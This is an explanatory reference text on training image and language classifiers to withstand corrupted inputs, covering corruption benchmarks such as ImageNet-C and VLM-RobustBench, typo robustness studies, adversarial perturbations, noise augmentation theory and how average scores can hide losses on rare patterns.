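# Training vision and language models to withstand noisy inputs, and what it costs on rare patterns

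## What input noise, robust training and underrepresented patterns are

An image or text classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers train it on examples labeled with the correct class, then score it on new test examples. Large language models, which learn by predicting text, can also classify inputs when given only an instruction. In use, the inputs to these systems are often worse than the training and test examples. Photos may be blurred by a shaking camera or a frosted lens, and text may contain typing errors or letters misread by scanning software. Accuracy falls on such inputs, and several training methods recover part of the loss. A recurring worry is that these methods reduce accuracy on patterns that are scarce in the training data, which barely changes the average score.

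### Input noise and wrong labels

Input noise is any change to an input that leaves its correct label unchanged. For example, a blurred photograph of a heron is still a photograph of a heron, and "teh film was great" is still praise. A corruption is one defined type of input noise at a stated severity. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defined 15 types for photographs, each at five severities. It attributed Gaussian noise (random grain) to low light, motion blur to quick camera movement, and blocky artefacts to file compression. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a newer test for models that take both images and text, has 42 types at three severities. For text, the usual examples are typing errors and characters misread by scanning software. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026)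 compared four everyday flaws in requests to a digital assistant. Typos did the most damage, swapping neighbouring words did a little, and typing everything in lower case did no measurable damage.

Wrong labels are a different fault from noisy inputs, because a mislabelled example pairs an intact input with a wrong answer. Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, kept every label correct and replaced pixels in the training images with random values. With 80% of the pixels replaced, small networks still correctly classified about 70% or more of clean test images, whether these showed handwritten digits, clothing or Japanese characters. The researchers attribute this to the class averages surviving the noise. At very high noise levels, the networks in effect picked the class whose average training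 image the test image most resembled.

People have to judge whether a change to an input preserves its label. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) allowed edits only to the inner letters of words with at least four letters, so that readers could still follow the sentence. This ruled out edits such as turning "not" into "now", which could reverse the meaning of a review. Heavy noise makes the label harder to judge. When three quarters of the pixels in an image of a digit are random, people can hardly recognize the digit either, so an error on such an image is weak evidence of a fault in the model.

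### Random corruption and worst-case perturbation

Ordinary input noise takes no account of the model. An adversarial perturbation is a small change that someone selects because it makes a particular model fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich express the difference as an average against a minimum. Let $f$ be the model, $x$ a test input and $y$ its correct label. Corruption robustness is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}\left(f(c(x))=y\right)\right],$$

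the chance of a correct answer averaged over corruptions $c$ that occur in practice. Adversarial robustness is often written

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\mathbb{P}\left(f(x+\delta)=y\right),$$

the chance of a correct answer under the most damaging change $\delta$ whose size stays below a small budget $b$.

The standard image example, reproduced in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), is a photograph of a panda that a classifier labels "gibbon" after a change no viewer would notice. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the method used to make it. The method computes whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the model's error, then moves every value by the same tiny amount in the direction that increases it. In the paper's demonstration on photographs, this amount was about the smallest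 difference that an 8-bit image file can record. Each step alone has almost no effect, but the effects add up over an image's many thousands of pixel values, whereas the effects of random steps mostly cancel.

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) shows that when the boundary between two classes is nearly flat, random noise must be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as the smallest worst-case change to flip the decision, where $d$ is the number of values in the input. For a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels, the factor is roughly 28.

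Language models behave similarly. Pruthi and colleagues swapped two letters in a film review that began "A triumph, relentless and beautiful", making "beuatiful", and the classifier's verdict changed from positive to negative. One character edit per review, chosen to fool the model, cut the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language model of the time, from 90.3% to 45.8%. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), the strongest setting of random keyboard typos in French lowered the scores of six newer language models by only 0.89 to 4.02 percentage points. The two results differ in language, task and model, so they only suggest that random typos do less harm than chosen edits. Chan, Liu and colleagues made a controlled comparison in *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026). They let an attack choose replacement tokens (the units of text that a language model reads), then put random tokens in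 the same positions. The chosen tokens disrupted the output more in all six small models they tested.

Training on random noise does not necessarily protect a network against attacks. In 2014 experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, a network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of attacked images. Training on random noise of the same maximum size as the attacks barely changed the error, which was 86.2% or 90.4% depending on the kind of noise. Training on attacked images reduced it to 17.9%. Defences against attacks can help with noise, however. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one such defence made predictions considerably more stable under common kinds of noise, even though later attacks had already broken it.

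### Clean accuracy, noisy accuracy and the robustness gap

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs a model gets right, and noisy accuracy is the share of corrupted test inputs it gets right. The robustness gap is clean accuracy minus noisy accuracy, in percentage points. A model with 92% clean accuracy and 60% noisy accuracy has a gap of 32 points.

A model's accuracy on clean inputs is a poor guide to its accuracy on noisy ones. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* covered 41 models, of which Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored highest on clean requests, at 71.8%. Typos lowered its score by nearly nine times as many points as they lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a later model in the same series. That ratio is rough, because the test used 500 requests and one random draw of typos. Results on medical images are similar. *Probabilistic Robustness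 in Medical Image Classification* (2026) reports 90.68% accuracy on clean slides of bowel tissue for ResNet-18, a common image network, and substantially lower scores under six natural corruptions. The larger ResNet-50 was more accurate on clean slides but not consistently more robust.

The gap can also mislead when it is reported without the clean accuracy, because a model that gets nothing right on clean inputs has a gap of zero. This happens with hard test sets. *BRUCE* (2026), a benchmark of scientific questions with images, reports clean accuracies of 21.74% for GPT-4.1 and 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 on chemistry questions. To avoid this problem, the intent-classification comparison concentrated on the 28 models that scored above 30% on clean requests.

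### The families of robust training

Robust training is any training procedure meant to improve a model's accuracy on noisy or adversarially attacked inputs. People often also use the term for some methods that act on the input or the prediction.

- Noise augmentation trains the model on randomly corrupted copies of the training inputs with their labels unchanged; Tahmassebpur and colleagues found that it worked best when the amount of noise in training was close to the amount at test time.
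- Varied augmentation mixes many different alterations, such as rotations, colour shifts and blends of several altered copies, so that the model does not adapt itself to a single corruption.
- Adversarial training uses inputs altered, within a size limit, in the way that most raises the model's error, and Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and attacked inputs equal weight in it.
- Randomized smoothing adds random noise to an input many times over and returns the class that the underlying model predicts most often.
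- Penalties on sensitivity add a term to the training objective that grows when a small change in the input moves the output; one version that Hendrycks and Dietterich describe pulls the class probabilities for a noisy image towards those for the clean image.
- Changes to the way a model reads its input remove or sidestep the noise before classification.

Methods that change how a model reads its input vary most. Pruthi and colleagues put a word recognizer in front of BERT to guess the intended word from the misspelled one, which raised accuracy under their one-character attack from 45.8% to 75%. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) tests models that read text as an image, because a typo can make a tokenizer split a familiar word into an unfamiliar sequence of tokens. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) describes filters that try to remove adversarial perturbations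 from an image before it reaches the classifier.

### Four senses of "underrepresented pattern"

Researchers who write about rare or underrepresented data can mean at least four things.

A tail class is a whole class with few training examples. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) assembled wildlife photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the American Southwest. At every camera, most of the pictures showed a few kinds of animal, and others hardly appeared. Rare conditions in medical datasets, an example from *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025), are also tail classes.

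An underrepresented pattern may instead be a group of people or texts that cuts across the classes. CivilComments is a collection of online comments labeled for toxicity, and a good filter should work equally well whichever identity group a comment mentions. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that when the CivilComments training set is grouped by both identity and label, the smallest group has 1,003 of the 148,304 comments, or 0.7%.

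Some underrepresented patterns are combinations that break a common correlation. Cows and beaches are each common in photographs, but a cow on a beach is unusual. Beery and colleagues report that a commercial image tagger ranked "cow" first, with 99% confidence, for a cow in an alpine pasture. For cows by the sea, its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no animal. The usual research example is blond men in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains that the set has so few blond men that models learn to treat a man's face as a sign that the hair is not blond.

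An atypical example is a correctly labelled input that is unlike most others of its class, however large the class is. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of lobsters against cluttered backgrounds. Such examples are not marked as atypical, so researchers identify them from the behaviour of models. One measure is a memorization score, which is how much more likely a model is to get an example right when it was trained on that example than when it was not. A crab mislabelled "lobster" is also hard to fit, so a procedure that skips hard examples may drop both the crab, which helps the model, and the cluttered lobster, which deprives the model of a valid pattern.

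A single input can belong to several of these categories, but a finding about one may not apply to another. The best evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who trained over 10,000 models on 12 datasets. In one set of experiments, they divided each network into a part that extracts features and a part that turns features into a decision, then retrained only the decision part on balanced data. Accuracy on the worst-scoring group rose by 11.9 points where the main problem was small classes and by 8.1 points where it was a misleading correlation. It did not change where an attribute was scarce, and it fell by 0.4 points where the test set contained attributes absent from training. They interpret this to mean that with small classes and misleading correlations, models have already learned adequate features but weigh them badly, while scarce attributes require better features.

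Those experiments tested rebalancing, so they give reason for caution about robust training but don't measure its effects. The same study also tested mixup, a form of augmentation that trains on blends of pairs of examples and is closer to robust training. Its effect differed between two datasets, even though "underrepresented" had the same sense in both. Mixup raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 77.5% on bird images with misleading backgrounds, but lowered it from 82.1% to 79.0% on cat and dog images that also had a misleading correlation.

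### How an average can hide the loss

Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, 200 of which show a rare pattern. Robust training raises accuracy on noisy images from 60% to 80% and lowers accuracy on clean images from 92.0% to 91.5%. On clean images of the rare pattern, accuracy falls from 70% to 45%. Most people would adopt the new model if they saw only the overall figures.

| Test images | Correct before | Correct after |
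|---|---|---|
| All 10,000, corrupted | 6,000 (60%) | 8,000 (80%) |
| All 10,000, clean | 9,200 (92.0%) | 9,150 (91.5%) |
| The 200 with the rare pattern, clean | 140 (70%) | 90 (45%) |
| The other 9,800, clean | 9,060 (92.4%) | 9,060 (92.4%) |

The model misclassified 50 more images of the rare pattern, which accounts for the entire half-point drop in accuracy on the 10,000-image test set. Accuracy on the other images did not change. The overall drop would have been the same if accuracy had fallen evenly across the test set, with only one more rare-pattern image misclassified. It would also have been the same if accuracy on the other 9,800 images had risen by half a point and accuracy on the rare pattern had fallen to 20.5%, which is lower than in the table.

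Noisy accuracy is no more informative. The 200 rare images can contribute at most two points to it, so a score of 80% is compatible with any result on them, including zero. The robustness gap can even shrink when the model gets worse on the rare pattern. If robust training leaves noisy accuracy on that pattern at 40% but lowers clean accuracy from 70% to 45%, the gap falls from 30 points to 5.

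## Measuring accuracy on noisy inputs

Noisy accuracy depends on which corruptions a tester applies and how strongly, so two careful tests of the same model can give very different figures. A sound test usually has five steps:

1. Choose corruptions that match the expected use. A model for roadside cameras needs fog, snow, motion blur and file compression, while a model for typed requests needs slips on the keyboards its users have.
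2. Set several severities for each corruption, from barely visible to severe, and look at samples to check that a person could still give the correct label.
3. Keep some types of corruption out of training, and out of every decision about the model's settings, because a model can get used to one corruption without tolerating others any better.
4. Score each type and severity separately, alongside accuracy on clean copies of the same inputs.
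5. Average last, and give more weight to the corruptions that users will meet more often, if anyone knows which those are.

Testers seldom do know. The benchmarks described below give every type equal weight, so frost counts for as much as file compression.

Separate scores for each kind of noise matter most when a remedy suits only one kind. When Hendrycks and Dietterich ran a denoising filter over test images before the network ResNet-50 classified them, the network's summary error score across 15 corruptions rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They thought the filter had probably smoothed away fine detail in images that had no grain to remove, which cancelled the gain on grainy ones.

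### ImageNet-C and its scores

The 15 corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich defined make up ImageNet-C, which became the usual test for image classifiers. A program applies them to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The corruptions fall into four groups:

- noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
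- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 types has five severities, which makes 75 settings. The program varies the details where it can, so no two images get the same fog pattern. Developers are not supposed to train on any of the 15 types. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four others for tuning (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and altered colour saturation), so that the main set stays unseen until the final test.

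Some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet, an early image network, misclassified 56.5% of images with altered brightness and 92.3% of images with impulse noise, averaged over severities. To put the types on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by AlexNet's. Let $\bar{E}_c^{f}$ be the error rate of model $f$ on corruption $c$, averaged over the five severities. The corruption error is

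$$\mathrm{CE}_c^{f}=\frac{\bar{E}_c^{f}}{\bar{E}_c^{\text{AlexNet}}},$$

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is its average over the 15 types:

$$\mathrm{mCE}^{f}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c^{f}.$$

Both usually appear as percentages. An mCE of 76.7 means that the model makes, on average over the types, 76.7% as many errors as AlexNet, not that it gets 76.7% of images wrong.

A model can earn a low mCE just by being more accurate on everything. The relative version therefore subtracts each model's error on clean images first:

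$$\text{Relative }\mathrm{CE}_c^{f}=\frac{\bar{E}_c^{f}-E_{\text{clean}}^{f}}{\bar{E}_c^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

Each difference is a robustness gap averaged over the severities, so this score is the model's average gap divided by AlexNet's.

### Two models that change places

The table shows how to calculate the scores of ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50 on pixelated images. The ResNet error rates are approximate because they are derived from rounded published scores.

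| Pixelation, average of five severities | AlexNet | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on clean images | 43.5% | 30.2% | 23.9% |
| Error on pixelated images | 71.8% | about 57% | about 55% |
| Corruption error | 100 | 80 | 77 |
| Rise in error (robustness gap) | 28.3 points | about 27 points | about 31 points |
| Relative corruption error | 100 | 97 | 111 |

ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes than ResNet-18 on pixelated images, but it loses more accuracy to pixelation. The averages over all 15 corruption types show the same pattern. ResNet-50 has the better mCE (76.7 against 84.7), while ResNet-18 has a slightly better relative mCE (103.9 against 105.0).

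Of these two networks, ResNet-50 is the better choice for a product with pixelated images, because users are affected by how many errors it makes on those images, not by how far its accuracy dropped from clean ones. The relative score instead helps a researcher tell whether a change made a network more tolerant of noise or only more accurate in general.

The relative score is also easier to distort. AlexNet's error rises by only 17.2 points under JPEG compression, and dividing by such a small number magnifies any difference. SqueezeNet, a compact network from the same comparison, has a corruption error of 134 for JPEG compression but a relative corruption error of 229. JPEG compression alone accounts for about 15 of the 117.9 points in SqueezeNet's relative mCE.

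### How current vision-language models do

The networks in that example are now outdated. *VLM-RobustBench*, from March 2026, tests 11 openly available models with 4 to 30 billion parameters that take an image and a question. None was given special robustness training for the test. The benchmark applies the 42 corruptions at three severities each, plus seven alterations that have no severity levels, such as turning the image upside down or inverting its colours. That gives 42 × 3 + 7 = 133 settings for each model and dataset.

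The researchers used 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which mostly tests whether a model can see what is in a picture, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which has harder questions from academic subjects. They altered only the images. They also ran every model without the image, because a model can sometimes guess an answer from the wording of the question. On average, including the image raised accuracy by 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro.

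This no-image baseline makes it possible to express the damage as a share of what the image contributed:

$$\mathrm{RCE}=\frac{\text{clean accuracy}-\text{noisy accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}-\text{accuracy without the image}}.$$

*VLM-RobustBench* also calls this ratio "relative corruption error," but it is a different measure from the ImageNet-C score of that name, and the two can't be compared. At 100%, the model does as badly as it would with no image. Qwen3-VL-4B exceeded 100% on two MMMU-Pro settings. Its worst drop there was 7.4 points, slightly more than the 7.1 points it had gained from clean images.

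The worst-case drop is the largest fall in accuracy across the 133 settings. The next table shows this drop on MMBench for one model from each of the four families. The no-image accuracies and mean drops are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy without image | Mean drop | Worst-case drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7% | 43.0% | 1.7 points | 29.4 points |
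| Molmo2-8B | 88.4% | 40.0% | 2.1 points | 33.9 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3% | 41.2% | 2.8 points | 32.1 points |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3% | 41.4% | 3.5 points | 30.5 points |

On average, noise barely reduces these models' accuracy. For all 11 models, the largest drop came from upsampling at its highest setting, which enlarges an image by filling in new pixels between the old ones. Elastic distortion caused nearly as large a drop, while heavy JPEG compression lowered the Qwen models' accuracy by only 0.3 points on average. The researchers suggest that because these models process images in small patches, operations that disturb local structure do more damage than those that change colour or add grain. They did not test this hypothesis.

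Higher severity settings did not reliably lower accuracy more. Low-severity glass blur lowered MMBench accuracy by an average of 8.1 points, more than most of the other corruptions did at high severity, and its effect shrank as severity rose. The published settings vary only the width of the blur, so pixels may not have moved less at low severity. Across all corruptions, accuracy did not fall steadily with severity in 30.2% of cases on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro. Some of this may be chance. The researchers fixed the random draws, which makes the results repeatable, but they tested only one draw per image on a few hundred questions.

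Letting a model reason before it answers raised accuracy on clean images but didn't help under the worst corruption. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 35.2% on clean MMMU-Pro questions when it answered directly, and the version trained to reason at length scored 50.0%. Under the strongest upsampling, they fell to about 26% and 27%. The reasoning version's drop was more than twice as large, so comparing drops alone would favor the direct version, even though the reasoning version was more accurate on clean images and about equally accurate on the most corrupted ones.

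Many answers can also change even when the net drop in accuracy is small. On MMMU-Pro, low-severity corruptions turned 2.16% of answers from right to wrong and 1.74% from wrong to right. Accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, but 3.9% of answers switched between right and wrong, and a user who sends the same picture twice may notice the changes.

### Typing errors in several languages

For text, the broadest comparison of this kind comes from Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*. They tested 18 open language models of 1 to 13 billion parameters in up to 12 languages. The five tasks were:

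- deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither (XNLI)
- answering questions about a passage (Belebele)
- answering multiple-choice exam questions (MMMLU)
- solving arithmetic word problems (MGSM)
- translating into and out of English (Flores200)

The program MulTypo imitates the errors people make when typing on a physical keyboard. It replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, inserts a letter, drops one, or swaps two that are typed with different hands. Long words get more errors than short ones, and the first letter of a word never changes. The typo rate is the number of typos divided by the number of words, and the study used rates of 10%, 40% and 70%. The program did not change the task instructions. It also did not change numbers, whether written in digits or in words, so that a changed quantity could not cause a wrong answer to an arithmetic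 problem.

Scores fell as typos increased, but by different amounts on different tasks. The Qwen models' average on arithmetic dropped from about 40% with clean text to about 27% at the highest typo rate. Their score on sentence pairs barely changed at a 10% typo rate. Even the OLMo models, trained mainly on English, lost less than 10 points on sentence pairs at a 70% typo rate.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that damaged words disrupt multi-step reasoning more than they disrupt a single classification. This is plausible because a solver who misreads one relation in a word problem will usually reach the wrong number, while someone comparing two sentences can often rely on their general meaning. They did not test this explanation, and others are possible. Models had at most 200 tokens for each arithmetic answer, so if typos made them write longer solutions, some answers could have been cut off.

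Part of the contrast comes from how the tasks are scored. Random guessing gets about a third of the sentence pairs right but almost none of the arithmetic problems. In a separate comparison on four languages, raising the typo rate from 10% to 70% lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters from 55.8% to 43.2% on sentence pairs and from 53.8% to 38.8% on arithmetic. Arithmetic lost more points (15.0 against 12.6), but the model lost over half of its margin above guessing on sentence pairs, compared with 28% of its arithmetic score. The claim that reasoning is more fragile than classification therefore holds in this study for points lost, but is less secure for how much ability survives.

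The effect of model size has a similar complication. Zhao and colleagues report the drop at a 10% typo rate as a percentage of the clean score. On that measure, larger models do better in two of the three families:

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (1B, 4B, 12B) | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| OLMo (1B, 7B, 13B) | 9.5% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen (1.7B, 4B, 8B) | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

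The smallest Gemma model scored about 23.8 on clean text and the largest about 61.4. Typos lowered their scores by 2.4 and 2.3 points respectively, so the robustness gap was practically the same. The larger model does much better on text with typos because it is much better in general.

Two common ways of improving scores on clean inputs did little to reduce the drop on noisy ones. Instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests, raised scores but often left the drop as large as before or larger. Adding more worked examples to the prompt barely changed the drop. The drop also varied by language. At a 10% typo rate, the Qwen models lost 5.6% of their score in English and 17.5% in Bengali.

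A later revision of the study added problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, including those set in 2026. The accuracy of three Qwen3 models generally fell as the typo rate rose, and the largest model held up best. Each language had only 60 problems, so each problem is worth 1.7 percentage points and small differences mean little. Like the models in *VLM-RobustBench*, these are far smaller than the leading commercial systems of 2026, so the size of their losses may not carry over to those systems.

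### Test noise that the model has already seen

Testing a model on corrupted inputs shows how it handles unfamiliar data only if it was not trained on similar inputs. This was easy to ensure when developers trained models on ImageNet's mostly clean photographs. But many newer models are trained on billions of images from the web, including blurred, grainy and heavily compressed ones.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, offer three pieces of evidence that this has made ImageNet-C less informative. When they searched LAION, a large public collection of web images, for the names of the old corruptions, they easily found similar pictures. By a standard measure of the distance between image collections, ImageNet-C was about 40 from LAION, while their new test was about 70. Models with similar scores on ImageNet-C had widely different scores on the new test. This evidence makes a high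 ImageNet-C score ambiguous, but it doesn't show directly that the web images caused the good scores. Showing that would require training the same model with and without them.

The new test uses six distortions that rarely occur on the web. They rebuild a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, shift its segments and colours as in a digital glitch, break it into bent vertical lines, cover it with geometric shapes, paste patches of other images over it, or alternate its brightness in a checkerboard. The test covers 16 broad classes, such as bird, boat and chair, with 273 photographs each. Applying every distortion at five intensities produces 131,040 test images.

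One large model, trained on web images and then on ImageNet, classified 99.8% of the clean images correctly. Its accuracy on the distorted ones ranged from 88.2% for the checkerboard to 24.6% for the pasted patches. Li and colleagues also tested 19 people, who saw each picture for two and a half seconds. The best models did about as well as the best person on three distortions and far better on the other three, although people still beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. Web-trained models have therefore improved on some distortions that were probably absent from their training data, so familiarity with the old corruptions cannot fully explain their progress.

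A test can reasonably include noise that the model saw in training. If a product will receive JPEG files, for example, a model trained on JPEG files is a good choice, and the test should include them. But the resulting score doesn't show how the model will handle corruptions nobody anticipated. LAION-C will also lose its value if developers train on it, and Li and colleagues ask them not to.

### Averages that hide one collapse

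The mean drops of two or three points in *VLM-RobustBench* hide a drop of around 30 points because they are averaged over 133 settings. If one setting lowers accuracy by 30 points and the other 132 have no effect, the mean drop is 0.23 points. For a product that enlarges every image before classifying it, only the setting with the large drop would matter.

Reporting the worst case alongside the mean fixes this, but the largest of many measured drops tends to be too high, because chance helps determine which setting comes out worst. An accuracy of 32% measured on 532 questions is uncertain by about four points in either direction, although comparisons on the same questions are more precise. A worst-case drop of 30 points on MMBench is plainly real, but the 5.6-point worst-case drop on MMMU-Pro for both Molmo2 models is worth retesting on new questions. The same caution applies to apparent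 gains. Qwen3-VL-4B did better on corrupted MMMU-Pro images than on clean ones, but the average gain was only about half a point, or two or three questions.

Losses on rare patterns call for separate scores by slice, or part of the test set, which a later part of this reference covers.

### Synthetic typos that differ from people's

A program that changes letters at random produces errors few people would make. Zhao and colleagues asked at least 15 people per language whether the typos in 30 sentences looked natural. In English, the judges accepted on average 10 of the 15 sentences with typos from MulTypo and 4.8 of the 15 with random edits. The difference was significant in all 12 languages except Arabic.

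The choice of typos can change the result more than the choice of model. At a 70% typo rate, Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) scored 38.8% on arithmetic with MulTypo, 16.4% with errors extracted from real corrections on Wikipedia, and 12.0% with random edits. Zhao and colleagues say MulTypo's effect generally falls between those of the other two, but in their figures it is the mildest in 12 of 15 comparisons, so it may understate the harm from real mistakes. The Wikipedia set is an imperfect reference, though, because some of its errors replace a word with one that has a different meaning.

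MulTypo also does not imitate touchscreens or automatic correction, which replaces a slip with a real but wrong word. A developer with access to users' messages, and permission to use them, can avoid much of this guesswork by labelling a few hundred that contain errors. Judges found sentences less natural as the typo rate rose, so results at 70% show how models break down but are a poor guide to ordinary use.

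### Corruption that changes the answer

Li and colleagues set the top intensity of each distortion in LAION-C so that either people or a typical vision model would do no better than chance. To check that the task was possible, they trained the large model described above on more than 336,000 images with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on images with pasted patches, from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, and to between 89.8% and 97.8% on the other four. The distorted images evidently still contain information about the class. But Li and colleagues think the trained model probably used cues that people don't, so the experiment doesn't show that a person would still give the same label.

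Other alterations leave the image clear but change the correct answer, so they are not input noise. After a horizontal flip, an object that was on the left is on the right, and after colour inversion a white car is black. *VLM-RobustBench* marks every response against the answer for the original image, so a model that describes the altered image accurately loses the mark. Accuracy on MMBench falls by 6.9 points after horizontal flips and by 10.1 after colour inversion, but the published averages do not separate real errors from accurate answers to a changed question. The remedy is to have people answer a sample of the corrupted questions without seeing the originals, then drop the items on which they no longer agree with the old answer.

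## Training image models on noisy and altered images

Noise augmentation, or training on corrupted copies of the images, works very well on the kind of noise used in training but much less reliably on other kinds. Later methods therefore vary the alterations or train the network to treat clean and altered copies of an image alike.

### Noise augmentation step by step

The developer first picks a type of noise. Gaussian noise adds an independent random amount to every pixel value. Salt-and-pepper noise sets randomly chosen pixels to the darkest or brightest possible value. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Each type has a strength, which is the spread of the added amounts, the share of pixels affected or the width of the blur.

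Next comes the share of training images to corrupt. If that share is $\alpha$, the network learns by minimizing

$$(1-\alpha)\,\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\left[\ell\big(f(\tilde{x}_{\eta}),y\big)\right],$$

averaged over the training images. Here $\tilde{x}_{\eta}$ is a copy of image $x$ with random noise $\eta$, and $y$ is the correct label, which is the same in both terms. The loss $\ell$ is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class.

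The developer must also decide whether to add noise to each image once and reuse the copy, or draw new noise every time the program loads the image. Drawing new noise approximates the average in the formula more closely and stops the network from memorizing one noise pattern.

### What small noise does to the training objective

Training on slightly noisy inputs is nearly the same as training on clean inputs with a penalty on how sharply the model's output changes with its input. Bishop showed this in *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (1995). Tikhonov regularization is a standard penalty of this kind.

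Take a network with a single output $f(x)$ and a target $t$, and measure the error by the squared difference. Add noise $\xi$ to the input, with mean zero and an independent variance of $\sigma^2$ in each component. For small noise, a Taylor expansion gives

$$f(x+\xi)\approx f(x)+\xi^{\top}\nabla f(x)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\xi^{\top}H\xi,$$

where $\nabla f$ is the gradient (how fast the output changes with each input value) and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives (how fast the gradient itself changes). Now subtract $t$, square the result and average over the noise. Terms with a single factor of $\xi$ vanish because the noise has mean zero. Dropping everything smaller than $\sigma^2$ leaves

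$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+\xi)-t)^2\right]\approx(f(x)-t)^2+\sigma^2\|\nabla f(x)\|^2+\sigma^2\,(f(x)-t)\,\mathrm{tr}\,H.$$

Bishop argued that the last term is negligible when the dataset is large. The function with the lowest squared error returns the average target for each input, so near the optimum $f(x)-t$ averages close to zero. This leaves the ordinary error plus $\sigma^2\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$, a term that is large wherever a small change in the input changes the output a lot.

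For a linear model, $f(x)=w^{\top}x$, the result is exact at any noise level because a linear function has no curvature. The penalty is $\sigma^2\|w\|^2$, as in ridge regression. With weights of 3 and 4 and $\sigma=0.1$, it is $0.01\times25=0.25$.

For curved functions, the approximation can be inaccurate when the noise is large. Let $f(x)=x^2$, with $x=1$ and a target of 1, so the clean error is zero. The gradient is 2, and the formula gives an average error of $4\sigma^2$ under noise. The exact value is $4\sigma^2+3\sigma^4$. At $\sigma=0.1$ the two are 0.0400 and 0.0403, but at $\sigma=1$ they are 4 and 7.

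The curvature term may also fail to average out when there are few training examples or the model is far from the optimum. Cross-entropy leads to a similar penalty but weights it differently. Noise that looks mild on each pixel can be large overall. For example, a 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so noise with $\sigma=0.1$ moves it a distance of about 5.5. The argument doesn't apply to blur, because blur shifts each image in a definite direction and the first-order term no longer cancels.

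*Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (Morisset, Durmus and Hardy, 2026) gives a more general version for models in which only the last layer is trained. With squared error and unchanged labels, the loss on altered copies exactly equals the error on the average features of the copies plus a penalty on how much the output varies between copies. This holds however strong the alteration is.

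Their salt-and-pepper example shows the difference from Gaussian noise. Suppose that a linear model reads the pixels directly, that each pixel value $x_j$ survives with probability $m$, and that a random value with mean zero and variance $s^2$ otherwise takes its place. The average copy is then the original image faded by the factor $m$, and the penalty is

$$(1-m)\sum_j w_j^2\left(m\,x_j^2+s^2\right).$$

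Gaussian noise penalizes every weight equally. Salt-and-pepper noise penalizes weights more on pixels with large values, since losing those changes the output most.

### How many noisy images are enough

Adding noise to a small share of the training images can be enough to improve robustness when the test images have the same noise. Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. They trained the network ResNet-18 on 45,000 of the images, kept 5,000 for validation and tested on the remaining 10,000. They tried three types of noise at three strengths each, corrupted between 0% and 100% of the training images, and trained ten networks for each setting.

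The strongest salt-and-pepper noise replaced 20% of the pixels. Networks trained only on clean images got about 25% of such test images right. When 10% to 20% of the training images had the same noise, accuracy on noisy test images rose to about 91%. Accuracy on clean images stayed between about 91% and 92%, so the gap between clean and noisy accuracy shrank from roughly 67 points to almost zero.

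The noisy ten per cent came to 4,500 images. The network went through the training set 100 times, so it processed a noisy image about 450,000 times.

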